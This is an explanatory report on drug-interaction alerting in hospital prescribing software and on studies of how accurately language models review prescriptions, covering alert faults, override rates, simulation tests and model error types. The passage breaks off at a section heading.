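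How many warnings a severity threshold lets through depends on which database grades the interactions. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* compares the grades that three databases gave to the same 107 drug pairs. Micromedex rated 65 of them major, Drugs.com 24 and Lexicomp 17, so a hospital that showed only major interactions would see warnings for almost four times as many of these pairs with Micromedex as with Lexicomp.

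Hospitals sometimes use override rates to decide which alerts to remove, but these rates can be misleading. At Leuven, doctors overrode 88.2% of alerts for very severe interactions, and a similar 86.6% of alerts for simvastatin or a related statin with a macrolide. Pharmacists reviewed many of the overrides and recommended a change in 12.6% of the statin-macrolide cases they reviewed, compared with 3.2% overall. Removing this alert because doctors usually override it would have removed one of the warnings that most often led to a recommendation.

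### Alerts that stop working unnoticed

An alert can also fail after working correctly for years. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four faults in the rule-based software built in-house at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One affected a reminder about amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug that commonly disturbs the thyroid gland. The software was supposed to suggest a thyroid test for anyone who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year.

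In November 2009, amiodarone's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the rule that triggered reminders. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so their reminders still appeared. New patients had the new code and would never get a reminder, but none was due in their first year, so the fault had no visible effect for a year. After that, the number of reminders fell gradually as new patients replaced old ones.

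Wright found the fault by chance in February 2013. He was demonstrating the software using this reminder as an example, and it didn't appear for test patients who should have triggered it. The hospital fixed the rule the next day. The researchers estimated, from the number of reminders before and after the fault, that the software should have shown 33,293 in the affected period. It showed 23,519, so 9,774 were missing. The number of patients affected was smaller, because the same reminder can appear several times for one person.

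*Thyroid Monitoring and Amiodarone-Induced Thyroid Disease in Australian General Practice* shows why thyroid tests matter. Over a quarter of the patients who had follow-up tests developed thyroid disease within 18 months of starting amiodarone, but 17.3% of all patients who started it had no tests. A simvastatin interaction rule with an outdated code would fail in the same way as the Boston reminder, although that reminder concerned monitoring.

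After this discovery, Wright and colleagues plotted the daily counts for all 201 active alerts and found that a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had failed for 850 days. Someone had apparently added conditions on sex and smoking status to the rule by mistake and left the values blank, so no child could meet them. The hospital's change log had no entry for this, so the researchers had to restore old backup tapes to find out why the reminder had failed.

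People notice a fault much sooner when it produces too many alerts. After a server restarted, a separate drug classification service began listing no drugs in the antiplatelet class, which includes aspirin. The software then recommended antiplatelet drugs to patients who were already taking them, and users complained almost immediately. The same fault could also suppress interaction alerts. If the macrolide class were empty, a rule about macrolides and simvastatin would never apply to clarithromycin, and doctors would see no strange alerts that might prompt them to report the fault.

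The researchers also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors responsible for clinical software at US healthcare organisations, and 27 had experienced at least one malfunction. Users had reported faults to 24 of them, and only nine had found any through ongoing testing. The sample was small and unrepresentative, and the survey could not count faults that nobody had noticed. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, later found similar patterns across organisations and record systems, including faults after code changes and upgrades.

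A hospital can look for silent faults by ordering clarithromycin and simvastatin for a test patient after every update and checking that the warning appears. Daily alert counts also help, but a sudden stop, as with the lead reminder, is easier to see than a slow decline.

### What a table of pairs leaves out

A checker with the right list, codes and tables can still miss a danger that depends on more than two drug names. *Severe Rhabdomyolysis Associated with Simvastatin and Role of Ciprofloxacin and Amlodipine Coadministration* (De Schryver, Wittebole and colleagues, 2015) describes a patient who tolerated simvastatin until a doctor added ciprofloxacin, an antibiotic that blocks CYP3A4 only weakly. The patient was also taking amlodipine, a blood pressure drug that interacts with simvastatin.

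A pairwise checker assesses simvastatin with amlodipine and simvastatin with ciprofloxacin separately. Suppose two drugs each raise the simvastatin level by half and their effects multiply. Together they would raise it to 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 times normal, but a checker with a threshold of twice normal would flag neither pair. Rules for three drugs are hard to write, and a single case can't prove that a combination caused harm. A patient on ten medicines has 45 pairs but 120 groups of three, and researchers have studied few of those groups.

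Whether a combination is dangerous can also depend on the dose. The FDA label allows up to 40 mg of simvastatin a day for most patients, but only 20 mg with amlodipine and 10 mg with verapamil or diltiazem, two other heart and blood pressure drugs. If the 70-year-old man also took amlodipine, his 40 mg would be twice the limit, but a dose-range checker that used the general limit would pass it. An interaction rule that ignored dose would have to warn about every patient on the two drugs, including those on a safe 10 mg, or about none. Medsafe reports that patients on diltiazem had reactions after an increase in their simvastatin dose. A check of drug names alone would return the same result before and after the increase.

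Timing causes a different kind of error. The software at Leuven looks for interacting drugs within seven days before or after a new prescription, whether or not the patient takes both at once. Half of its 38,409 very severe alerts involved two anticoagulants, and doctors often overrode these alerts, explaining that they were replacing one drug with the other. Pharmacists reviewed 8,159 of these overrides and found that the patient was still on both drugs in only 88 cases. For other drugs, seven days is too short. Amiodarone can stay in the body for months, so simvastatin started two weeks after the last amiodarone tablet could still interact with it.

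Whether a pair of drugs is dangerous can also depend on the patient's laboratory and heart test results. Some drugs lengthen the QT interval, a measurement on a heart tracing, and a long interval raises the risk of a dangerous heart rhythm. Almost a third of Leuven's very severe alerts were for pairs of these drugs, but the software did not use the patient's QT measurement. Doctors overrode 83.6% of these alerts, sometimes because the interval was normal or they were already monitoring it.

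### Rules that use patient data

A patient-specific rule checks facts such as dose and timing as well as the drug names. It might warn about simvastatin with amlodipine only when the simvastatin dose is above 20 mg, or about two anticoagulants only when the patient takes both on the same day. Van De Sijpe and colleagues cite several studies in which such rules substantially reduced interaction alerts. Their own figures suggest that a rule requiring a real overlap would have removed most of the anticoagulant alerts while keeping the 88 that needed action.

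Leuven already uses patient-specific rules in a separate service, in which pharmacists check high-risk prescriptions every day except Sunday. *Development and implementation of “Check of Medication Appropriateness” (CMA)* covers the service's first 18 months. The pharmacists checked 39,481 alerts, wrote notes to doctors for 7% of them and telephoned doctors for 1.6%, so more than nine in ten alerts still led to no action. However, half of all the alerts were interaction alerts from the ordinary pairwise software that doctors had already overridden. These figures don't measure how many injuries the pharmacists prevented.

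An alert can be useful even when it doesn't change treatment. In *QT prolongation alerts lead to monitoring but rarely to therapeutic changes*, Simona, Lourenço and colleagues (2026) found that doctors in Geneva usually responded to QT alerts by monitoring the patient. Monitoring may be the right decision for a patient who needs both drugs.

Patient-specific rules can also make a checker miss combinations it would otherwise catch. A rule that warns only when the QT interval is long will not alert for a patient who has never had a heart tracing. The Leuven pharmacists avoided this by treating a missing measurement as a reason to contact the doctor. Software can also flag missing measurements, but this produces more alerts.

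The pharmacists' review covers only alerts that doctors have overridden. If the man's simvastatin is missing from his record, the checker raises no alert, his doctor has nothing to override, and the case never reaches the pharmacists. Better rules would not change this, because someone would still have to think to ask him what else he takes.

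## What do language models get wrong when they review or recommend medicines?

When a language model gives advice, it can consider details that a table of drug pairs leaves out, such as whether a patient is frail, has poor kidney function or stopped a drug last year. But these details also give it more to misread. In the most detailed test on real patients, the NHS study by Normand and colleagues, the model flagged every patient who had a problem but often gave the wrong advice about what to do.

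### How the NHS study marked the model

The researchers drew 300 patients from a pool of 200,000 adults. A hundred had met at least one of ten criteria for hazardous prescribing, such as taking methotrexate without folic acid, a vitamin that reduces its side effects. Another hundred met none of the criteria but were similar in age, sex and number of prescriptions. To choose the remaining hundred, who also met none, the researchers first ran the model, then picked 50 patients it had flagged and 50 it had not. They later excluded 23 patients because of poor or insufficient data.

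An experienced clinician who had no part in building the system read the same records as the model and marked its answers. The clinician could see each answer while judging the case, which probably made agreement more likely. The marking had three levels, and an answer had to pass one level to reach the next:

- Did the model flag the patients who had a problem? The clinician found a problem in 206 patients, and the model flagged all of them. It also flagged 12 of the 71 who had none.
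- Did it list the right problems? It did so for 121 of the 206. For 57 others it mixed real problems with false ones, and for 28 everything it listed was correct but it missed something.
- Did it propose the right action? Of the 121 patients, 71 got a fully correct proposal, 46 a partly correct one and four a wrong one.

The model therefore gave a fully correct review to only 71 of the 206 patients who needed a change, or about one in three. The overall figure of 46.9% is higher because it includes 59 patients for whom the model correctly proposed no change.

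The 28 incomplete lists would be especially hard for a reviewer to catch, because every item on them is correct. A pharmacist would discover the missing problem only by reading the record herself.

Checking the flags would also take a lot of work. Even among patients who met none of the criteria, the model flagged 46.3%, and the clinician agreed with 46 of the 51 flags reviewed in this group. If a surgery ran the model on 10,000 such adults, staff would have about 4,600 flags to check, and about 450 of them would be false.

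A simple database query can apply the hazard criteria, which allows a rough comparison between the model and rule-based software. In 52 patients, the clinician agreed that a criterion had identified a real problem. The model flagged all 52 patients but named that problem in only 43, missing nine hazards that the query had found. However, the clinician disagreed with about 30% of the query's flags. Running both tools would catch some hazards that the model misses, but someone would still have to sort out the false alarms.

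### Five kinds of failure

Normand and colleagues found 178 failures in 148 patients and sorted them into five types.

| Type of failure | Number | Example of the model's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Acting despite uncertainty | 51 | Stop the contraceptive pill because of a pregnancy recorded five months earlier, without checking whether the woman was still pregnant |
| Applying guidelines without regard to the patient | 49 | Restart four heart drugs in a very frail 80-year-old woman who had stopped them nine months earlier |
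| Misunderstanding how the NHS works | 30 | Start insulin in a woman with type 1 diabetes, who was probably already getting it from a hospital |
| Wrong facts | 25 | Treat Monomil XL, an angina drug, as if it contained clopidogrel, which prevents blood clots |
| Right goal, unsafe route | 23 | Stop the pill in a severely obese woman before arranging other contraception |

In one case where the model acted despite uncertainty, a patient was taking methotrexate for a rheumatic disease along with naproxen, an anti-inflammatory painkiller. Such painkillers can slow how quickly the kidneys remove methotrexate, so the model was right to flag the pair, as an interaction checker would. But it also recommended withholding the methotrexate. The clinician objected that this could cause a relapse of a serious disease, and that the GP should speak to the rheumatologist first. The paper's main text links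 the recommendation to the interaction, while its list of cases says the model recommended withholding the drug until the patient had received advice on drinking less alcohol. In both versions, the model did not recommend contacting the rheumatologist. A reviewer who checked only whether the two drugs interact would have found that the model was right about the interaction and might have approved the wrong action.

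The model also mistook deliberate combinations of tablets for errors. A 56-year-old woman was prescribed ramipril, a blood pressure drug, in 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg tablets because her doctor intended a daily dose of 3.75 mg, which no single tablet provides. The model flagged the two strengths as a duplication and recommended stopping the smaller tablet, which would have cut her dose by a third. For another woman, who took 2 mg and 4 mg tablets of a similar drug, perindopril, the model recommended a single 6 mg tablet, which does not exist.

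The researchers had tried to prevent this mistake by telling the model, in the written instructions that came with each record, that doctors often combine prescriptions to reach a dose. They also told it that missing preventive drugs did not call for action in very frail patients, but it still recommended restarting all four heart drugs in the 80-year-old.

### Failures of context and failures of knowledge

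Normand and colleagues class 153 of the 178 failures (86%) as failures of context. In these cases, they argue, the model knew enough about the drugs but misapplied its knowledge to the patient or the health service. They conclude that better reference material would fix only a minority of the mistakes. A lookup would have corrected the errors about Monomil XL, which the model took for three different kinds of drug in three patients, but not the model's failure to ring the rheumatologist.

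The exact share of failures in the "wrong facts" group depends on how borderline cases are classified. The perindopril case counts as a misunderstanding of NHS practice, but the model's mistake was about which tablets exist. Another case counts as applying guidelines too rigidly because the model recommended a lower dose of apixaban, an anticoagulant, for a 68-year-old man with raised creatinine. The guidelines require a further reason to lower the dose, such as an age of at least 80 or a weight of no more than 60 kg. A short dosing rule would have got this right. Moving such cases into the "wrong facts" group would raise its share, but more than 60 would have to move before it made up half of the failures.

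The test's design probably contributed to the failures of context. The records lacked doctors' free-text notes and complete hospital data, so the reason for a prescription was sometimes missing. The model had to answer in a single response and couldn't ask questions or look anything up. The researchers also instructed it to give decisive advice and ruled out answers such as a referral with no further action, because they didn't want it to tell everyone to see a specialist.

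In the most dangerous failure in the study, the model recommended immediately stopping verapamil for a 76-year-old woman with heart failure and an irregular heartbeat. Verapamil can worsen heart failure, but she was taking it to control her heart rate, so her doctor needed to consider a safer replacement first. The prompt may have contributed to the error, because its example of a correct answer began "Stop verapamil immediately". The researchers did not test whether a different example would have changed the advice. They had less than a month between finalizing the system and losing access to the data.

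Some failures occur even when the model has the information it needs. A 95-year-old man appeared to be taking both ramipril and quinapril, two drugs of the same kind. According to a note on his record, he was taking ramipril only until quinapril came back into stock, but the model still flagged a dangerous duplication.

A comparison of other models gives some evidence that medical knowledge is not the main obstacle. MedGemma-27B, a 2025 Google model with extra medical training, scored 0.24 out of 1, while Gemma 3, a general model of the same size and year, scored 0.20. The general-purpose gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, scored 0.46, but it is more than four times as large, so its higher score could come from better reasoning, more knowledge or both. Setting gpt-oss-120b to reason for longer did not improve its score, which was 0.44.

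### Wrong doses

Some of the wrong facts were about dose limits. A 49-year-old man was taking 30 mg of citalopram, an antidepressant. The model flagged this as an overdose based on a 20 mg limit for people over 45, but the limit at his age is 40 mg. There is a lower limit for older patients, so the error would have looked plausible to a reviewer who only half remembered the rule.

The model also treated anti-inflammatory gels as if they were tablets. It recommended that an 82-year-old woman with kidney disease immediately stop using her gel, although gels put too little of the drug into the blood to cause the effects the model warned of.

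The dose-range checkers described earlier always apply the limit in their tables, so a wrong limit produces the same error in every patient, and one correction to the table fixes it. A language model may give the right limit for one patient and the wrong one for the next, so a pharmacist has to check the figure each time.

### How much harm the advice would cause

An experienced clinician graded the harm each failure would likely cause if someone followed the advice without checking it. The clinician expected no harm from 48.3% of the failures, mild harm from 43.5%, and moderate harm from 7.5%. Moderate harm meant that the patient would need extra treatment or suffer permanent damage. Only the verapamil advice could have caused severe harm, and the clinician did not expect any of the failures to cause death.

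These percentages amount to about 14 failures of moderate or greater severity in 277 patients, or roughly one in every 20 reviews. The rate would probably be lower in the general population because the study included many high-risk patients. But Normand and colleagues point out that reviewing long-term medicines carries fewer chances of serious harm than emergency prescribing, so the grades are not evidence that the same model would be safe in an intensive care unit.

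The model did worse with patients who took more medicines. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average score was 0.83 for patients on four or fewer medicines and 0.65 for those on 15 or more. Its advice is therefore least reliable for the patients who most need a medication review.

### Better results on textbook cases

Language models look much stronger in tests based on textbooks. In *Human-Level and Beyond*, Yang, Bian and colleagues (2025) built RxBench, a set of prescription review questions from training textbooks for Chinese clinical pharmacists. They gave 100 of the questions to 27 hospital pharmacists, who had two hours and no reference books. They also tested 18 language models from late 2024 and 2025. The table gives the range of average scores for three ranks of pharmacist.

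| Type of question | Questions | Pharmacists | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct option | 51 | 83–90% | 94% (Grok-4, July 2025) |
| Several correct options | 10 | 20–23% | 80% (Qwen3-235B, April 2025) |
| Short written answer | 39 | 0.25–0.32 out of 1 | 0.43 out of 1 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, May 2025) |

The seemingly enormous gap on questions with several correct options comes from only ten of them, and a candidate had to choose exactly the right set. On a measure that gives credit for partly correct sets, the pharmacists scored 0.74 to 0.77 and the leading models scored above 0.92. A ban on reference books also puts pharmacists at a disadvantage they don't have at work.

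The written answers are closest to a real review, because the candidate has to find the problem and suggest a remedy. The best model earned less than half the marks on them, and GPT-4o (the November 2024 version) scored 0.23, below all three groups of pharmacists. The scoring may have favoured the models somewhat. An answer got no marks if it named the wrong type of error, and part of the remaining score depended on how closely the wording matched the textbook's, so a pharmacist who gave sound advice in her own words could lose marks.

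Yang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-32B, a medium-sized model from April 2025, on about 2,500 further cases. Its score on the written questions rose by almost 30% and passed those of all the other models. Specialized training can therefore help with such questions, but the gain may be smaller with real patients because the training cases came from the same kind of textbook as the test.

### A pharmacists' competition

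*Performance of large language models in prescription review* (Huang, Sun and Liu, 2026) tested five models in April 2026 on 100 prescriptions from a Chinese pharmacy competition, which contained 270 known problems. Asked to list everything wrong with each prescription, Kimi K2 found 70% of the problems, DeepSeek 65%, Qwen3.5-Plus 57%, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro 52% and ChatGPT 45%. The ChatGPT version was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so its last place is weak evidence about OpenAI's newer models.

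No pharmacists took the test, so it can't show whether any model would have beaten them. It can't show the rate of false alarms either. Every prescription contained at least one problem, and the researchers did not deduct marks for problems that a model made up, so a tool that listed 20 objections to every prescription could have done well.

On average, the models found 78% of unsuitable dosage forms and routes, which are often visible in the prescription itself, but only 41% of drugs that didn't fit the diagnosis. For doses and directions, the share of problems found ranged from 45% for ChatGPT to 79% for DeepSeek. No model was best at everything. Qwen found 73% of the interactions but only 17% of the drugs that didn't fit the diagnosis, while Doubao found 30% of the interactions and 59% of those drugs. A hospital that chose a model by its overall score could therefore get one that was weak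 on the errors it most wanted to catch.

### Why real records are harder

A patient's record may lack a fact needed for the decision, and the correct next step may be to phone a specialist or ask the patient. Test questions include everything needed for the official answer, and multiple-choice questions have no option to seek more information, so a model loses no marks by always answering immediately.

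An unusual detail is also more likely to be an error in a test question than in a real patient record. If a question mentions two strengths of ramipril, the writer probably put them there as an error to find, whereas in a real record the prescriber often intended both. A model that objects to everything unusual will therefore do well in exams but raise many false alarms when it reviews real patients' medicines.

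The correct answer is less certain in practice than in a textbook question, where it is agreed before publication. Two good doctors might disagree about whether a frail patient should stay on a statin. The NHS study relied on one clinician's judgment, so some of the model's "failures" could be reasonable alternatives.

The scores don't measure how much harder real records are, because the NHS study used a different model from the Chinese tests and marked it more strictly. It gave full credit only if the whole review was correct, while Huang and colleagues counted each problem separately. Their prescriptions had an average of 2.7 problems, so a model that found each problem independently 70% of the time would find all of them in about 38% of prescriptions (0.7^2.7). By the NHS standard, the best competition result could be lower than the NHS result of 46.9%. A fair comparison would test the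 same models on both kinds of case and mark them in the same way. It would also include pharmacists with access to a model, as a trial in Singapore did.

### Too many interaction warnings, and some misses

Interactions are simpler to test because the model needs only a list of drugs. Blotske and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini and LLaMA3-70B, both from 2024, and MedGemma-27B on 250 lists of four to six drugs, each with exactly one interacting pair. The models found the pair in 69 to 80% of the lists. When they only had to choose which of two drugs interacted with a third, they were right 82 to 87% of the time.

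The correct answers came from LexiDrug, a commercial database. Every list contained an interaction, so these tests could not show how often the models would warn about a safe list.

Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions* that false alarms could be a serious problem. In September 2025 they gave ChatGPT-5 the medication lists of 101 intensive care patients at a Turkish hospital. They asked it to report only major interactions and combinations to avoid, which correspond to grades D and X in UpToDate, a commercial interaction checker. ChatGPT-5 produced 726 alerts, and the researchers checked UpToDate's grades for the same drug pairs.

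| UpToDate's grade | ChatGPT-5 alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| X: avoid the combination | 21 | 3% |
| D: consider changing treatment | 59 | 8% |
| C: monitor | 262 | 36% |
| B: no action needed | 35 | 5% |
| No interaction listed | 349 | 48% |

Only 80 of the alerts (11%) were for pairs that UpToDate also placed in the two serious grades. ChatGPT-5 also missed 25 interactions that UpToDate graded D.

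The paper reports a sensitivity of 69.8% and a specificity of 52.4%, but it uses these terms in an unusual way. The researchers took 84 patients with a serious interaction and compared whether ChatGPT-5 and UpToDate assigned grade D or grade X. The 69.8% is therefore not the share of dangerous interactions that ChatGPT-5 found. The paper's counts are also hard to reconcile, because it reports a median of zero UpToDate interactions per patient but a serious interaction in 84 of the 101 patients.

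UpToDate is also an imperfect standard, because knowledge bases often disagree about which pairs interact. Some of the 349 unlisted interactions may therefore be real. The researchers neither asked experts to judge them nor checked whether any patient came to harm. ChatGPT-5 also had no information about doses or kidney function. Even so, reviewing an average of seven supposedly serious interactions per patient would be a heavy burden for intensive care doctors.

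The same tendency appeared in a 2025 study by Tayeb and colleagues, cited by Ceylan and colleagues, that compared ChatGPT-5's answers with experts' judgement on 500 standardized oral surgery cases. ChatGPT-5 found 98.0% of the serious interactions but also wrongly flagged 43.3% of the cases without one (a specificity of 56.7%). It may have missed so few because these cases were simpler than those of intensive care patients.

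Other versions of ChatGPT have warned too little. In a 2025 study by Bischof and colleagues, cited by Ceylan and colleagues, ChatGPT found 80 interactions while conventional checkers found 280, and it missed the risk of a long QT interval. The version used is unclear, so a hospital can't assume that the one it has today also warns too little.

### Choosing a medicine

A model that recommends a medicine has to identify the risk without an existing prescription to check. *RxSafeBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,443 consultations written by software. Each ended with a choice of three drugs: one unrelated to the patient's symptoms, one that would treat them but was unsafe because of an illness or another medicine mentioned in the conversation, and one that was both suitable and safe.

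The best of eight models, DeepSeek-R1 from January 2025, chose the safe drug in 59% of cases where the risk came from the patient's condition and 38% where it came from an interaction. Random guessing would give 33%, and the other seven models, including GPT-4 from 2023, did worse than that on interactions. A likely reason is that the unsafe option was the obvious treatment, so a model that matched drugs to symptoms and ignored the rest of the conversation would choose it almost every time.

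This test's answer key is less reliable than those of the textbook tests. It counts a drug as safe if the drug can treat the condition and isn't listed as having the particular risk raised in the conversation, but the drug could still be a poor choice for another reason. GPT-4, rather than doctors, also rated the cases and selected the best ones. Some answers marked wrong may therefore be defensible, and newer models may do better. Reviewers still need to look for the mistake this test captures, where advice suits the symptom but overlooks a detail mentioned earlier.

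### Different answers to the same question

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same record can produce different advice each time. Normand and colleagues ran their model ten times on each patient and used another language model to score the answers against the clinician's findings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best and worst answers for the same patient differed by an average of 0.55. Only 27 of 190 patients got highly consistent reviews. The scoring model added little of this variation, since it gave almost the same score when it marked an answer again.

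The decision to flag a patient was more stable than the advice, at least for patients with problems. After flagging a patient once, the model did so again in 96.4% of later runs, but after clearing a patient, it did so again in only 62.9%. The clinician had found no problems in the patients the model originally cleared, so most of the new flags would be false alarms. The specificity of 83.1% therefore describes a single run, and a surgery that repeated the review every month could see many more problem-free prescriptions flagged over a year.

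How much a model's answers vary when a question is repeated depends on the task. Blotske and colleagues asked each question nine times and measured how reliably the models repeated a correct answer. The figure was 31 to 43% when the models judged the severity of an interaction, and 74 to 94% when they chose between two drugs. In the study by Bischof and colleagues, ChatGPT gave inconsistent answers to 90% of repeated prompts.

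Developers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, which the Ceylan and Yang teams both set to zero. This makes answers easier to reproduce but does not make them more accurate. In the competition test, Huang and colleagues ran every model twice, a day apart. GPT-4o-mini was among the most consistent, with a reliability score of 0.94 out of 1, but it missed 148 of the 270 problems. A pharmacist who gets the same answer twice still has to check whether it is right.

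## How often do alerts stop a dangerous prescription?

An alert stops a dangerous prescription only if it appears and the prescriber changes the order. Even then, the patient may be no better off, because many dangerous orders would have caused no injury and the replacement treatment also has risks. Most studies measure only one of these steps, and nearly all test rule-based software that warns prescribers.

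### How often an alert appears

Researchers can find out whether software warns about a dangerous order by entering one on purpose. The Leapfrog Group, which rates the safety of US hospitals, runs such a test every year, and nearly 3,000 hospitals took it in 2024. Staff create 10 to 14 fictitious patients, with ages, weights, diagnoses and laboratory results, in the hospital's live record system. Prescribers then enter test orders and write down any warnings. The score is the share of unsafe orders that produced a correct warning.

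*Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) used this test to compare the Medi-Span knowledge base with the hospitals that had installed it. The researchers first tested Medi-Span at its factory settings, with every possible alert switched on. The table compares those scores with the hospitals' average scores in 2018.

| Type of unsafe order | Factory settings | Hospital average |
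|---|---|---|
| Drug the patient is allergic to | 100% | 97% |
| Wrong route | 50% | 95% |
| Single dose too high | 100% | 81% |
| Daily dose too high | 100% | 80% |
| Drug interaction | 100% | 78% |
| Duplicate treatment | 100% | 75% |
| Drug unsuitable for the diagnosis | 100% | 36% |
| Drug unsuitable in old age | 100% | 22% |
| All types | 94% | 66% |

Hospitals did best on checks that need only the order and an allergy list, and much worse on checks that depend on a diagnosis or on special rules for older patients. On a separate count of orders that could have killed the patient, the product scored 100% and the hospitals averaged 81%. In every category, hospital scores ranged from 0% to 100%.

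Much of the gap probably comes from local settings. A hospital can choose how severe an interaction must be before a warning appears, how far a dose may exceed the recommended maximum, and which groups of drugs count as duplicates. Missing data can also prevent an alert. For example, most hospitals find it hard to keep pregnancy status up to date, so the software may not warn about a drug that harms the fetus.

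Two of the five researchers work for Wolters Kluwer, which sells Medi-Span, and the finding that hospitals' settings matter most suits the company. The comparison also favours the product somewhat. The researchers tested it outside any record system, so the test didn't include the faulty connections and incomplete data found in hospitals. They also left out orders that depend on laboratory results or drug levels, which would include the double dose of co-trimoxazole for the small woman with poor kidneys.

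But other evidence also suggests that local settings affect scores. Among the 358 hospitals that used the Medi-Span knowledge base from 2017 to 2019, the brand of record system explained only about 0.1% of the variation in scores. Co and colleagues also cite preliminary 2024 test results for two hospital groups, each of which used a single record system and knowledge base. Scores ranged from 69 to 93% across the 17 hospitals in one group and from 26 to 89% across the 16 in the other. The same prescription could therefore trigger a warning at one hospital but not at another in the same group.

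Scores have risen. The average for the Medi-Span hospitals went from 61% in 2017 to 69% in 2019, and recent averages across all hospitals are about 75%, which means about a quarter of the unsafe test orders still produce no correct warning. *Inpatient EHR User Experience and Hospital EHR Safety Performance* explains that Leapfrog publishes the results every year, so hospitals have a reason to improve their scores. Part of the rise may come from hospitals tuning their software to the kinds of orders in the test, although Leapfrog gives each hospital a slightly different set.

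### Similar tests in England

English hospitals show the same variation. In *A simulation study to quantitatively assess the performance of electronic prescribing systems*, Klein, Tsanas and colleagues (2025) developed a set of test prescriptions called ePRaSE. Sixty-eight pharmacists tried it at 45 NHS trusts, the organisations that run public hospitals. The trusts used 13 prescribing systems, whose ability to identify risky prescriptions varied considerably, even between trusts with the same system. The pharmacists volunteered, so their trusts may not be typical.

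An earlier test of prescribing for children had much worse results. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Electronic prescribing does not prevent most harmful paediatric prescribing errors, study finds* (2019), pharmacists at 15 NHS hospitals simulated 49 wrong orders that experts had agreed were likely to cause harm. The orders included wrong doses and drugs the patient was allergic to. The software prevented the error in 3.4% of cases and gave no warning in 74.0%.

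The share of errors that alerts stop in practice may be higher than 3.4%, because the pharmacists in the test were trying to enter orders they knew to be wrong, whereas a doctor who had made the same mistake by accident might have changed it after a warning. The software offered some kind of decision support in 25.8% of the simulations, so even if doctors had heeded every warning, it could have stopped at most about a quarter of the errors. None of the seven systems in the test had been designed specifically for children.

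These results are several years old, but the variation in England persists. The national safety investigator, HSSIB, warned in *NHS hospitals shouldering digital prescribing safety risks* (May 2026) of significant unwarranted differences in how hospital prescribing software is designed, bought and regulated.

### Why most alerts are false

A hospital could raise its score by switching on every alert, but prescribers would then see many more warnings about sound orders. Because dangerous orders are rare, even fairly accurate software produces mostly false alerts. Suppose prescribers write 10,000 orders, of which 100 are dangerous, and the software has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%:

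- It flags 80 of the 100 dangerous orders.
- It also flags 990 of the 9,900 sound orders.
- Of its 1,070 alerts, 80 (7.5%) are true and 990 (92.5%) are false.

Prescribers who overrode every alert would be correct about 93% of the time, but they would also let through all 80 dangerous orders that the software found.

The override rate by itself therefore reveals very little. The next table shows three imaginary groups of prescribers who receive the same 1,070 alerts.

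| How prescribers respond | Override rate | Dangerous orders stopped | Overrides that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge every alert correctly | 92.5% | 80 of 100 | None |
| Change 80 orders at random | 92.5% | About 6 of 100 | 7.5% |
| Override everything | 100% | None | 7.5% |

The first two groups have the same override rate, but one stops 80 dangerous orders and the other about six. The last column can mislead too. An auditor who found that 7.5% of overrides were wrong might conclude that prescribers were using the alerts well, even though they could be ignoring every alert. To measure whether alerts work, researchers need to know how many flagged dangerous orders prescribers changed.

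Multiplying a hospital's 78% score for interactions by a 10% acceptance rate does not show that alerts stop 8% of dangerous interactions. The 10% includes responses to false alerts, and prescribers may accept true ones much more often.

### What studies of overrides have found

*Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 articles and found that doctors overrode 90% of interaction alerts (confidence interval 85 to 95%). O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) put the figure at 79.8% in a preprint, *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*. The studies it included reported rates from 55.4 to 95.7% and covered different hospitals, drugs and severity settings, so the pooled averages are a poor guide to the rate at any one hospital.

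In the example above, prescribers who judged every alert correctly would have an override rate close to the pooled 90%. We therefore can't tell from the pooled rates how often prescribers judge alerts well and how often they dismiss them out of habit.

Some researchers have examined whether overrides were justified, and their results vary even more. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. This range probably reflects differences in which alerts researchers examined and what they counted as appropriate, as well as in doctors' behaviour. A study limited to the most dangerous combinations would probably find a higher share of inappropriate overrides than one that included every minor warning. Reviewers who require a written justification will also find a higher share than those who ask only whether the treatment was defensible.

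Written justifications are often missing or uninformative. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, one of the most common was "Will monitor", which could mean that the doctor had ordered a blood test or had picked the quickest way past the screen. Researchers could tell the difference by checking whether the test took place. If it did, the override, like those of the QT alerts in Geneva, was not simply a dismissal of the warning.

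Pharmacists override alerts too. *Evaluation of overridden drug utilization review DUR alerts* examined the dispensing software of an outpatient pharmacy, where pharmacists overrode a median of two alerts in a single review, with a range of one to 89. They added a comment explaining their decision for only 1.2% of the interaction alerts they overrode, and all the alerts with comments concerned severe, contraindicated combinations. The record doesn't show whether pharmacists had good reasons for overriding the other 98.8%.

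### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue means people pay less attention to warnings because they have seen so many. The San Francisco resident who overrode the overdose warning is a plausible example. But a high override rate is weak evidence of fatigue, because a fully attentive doctor would also override most false warnings.

O'Sullivan and colleagues found no consistent measure of alert fatigue across 44 studies and called for a standard definition. A direct test would check whether the same people respond worse to the same kind of true alert as the number of false alerts rises. Researchers could test this in a simulation by giving two groups of doctors the same seeded errors, with ten false alerts for one group and 100 for the other. If both groups corrected the same number of errors, the number of false alerts would not be the problem.

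If doctors override alerts because they are tired of them, a hospital that cuts the number should help them notice the rest. If they override alerts because most are irrelevant to the patient, a cut helps only when it removes the irrelevant ones. The 2024 review found that override rates stayed high even after software changes had greatly reduced the number of alerts. This may be because most of the remaining alerts were still false. If the software in the example produced half as many false alerts, 495 of its 575 alerts (86%) would still be false.

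### Whether prescribing improves

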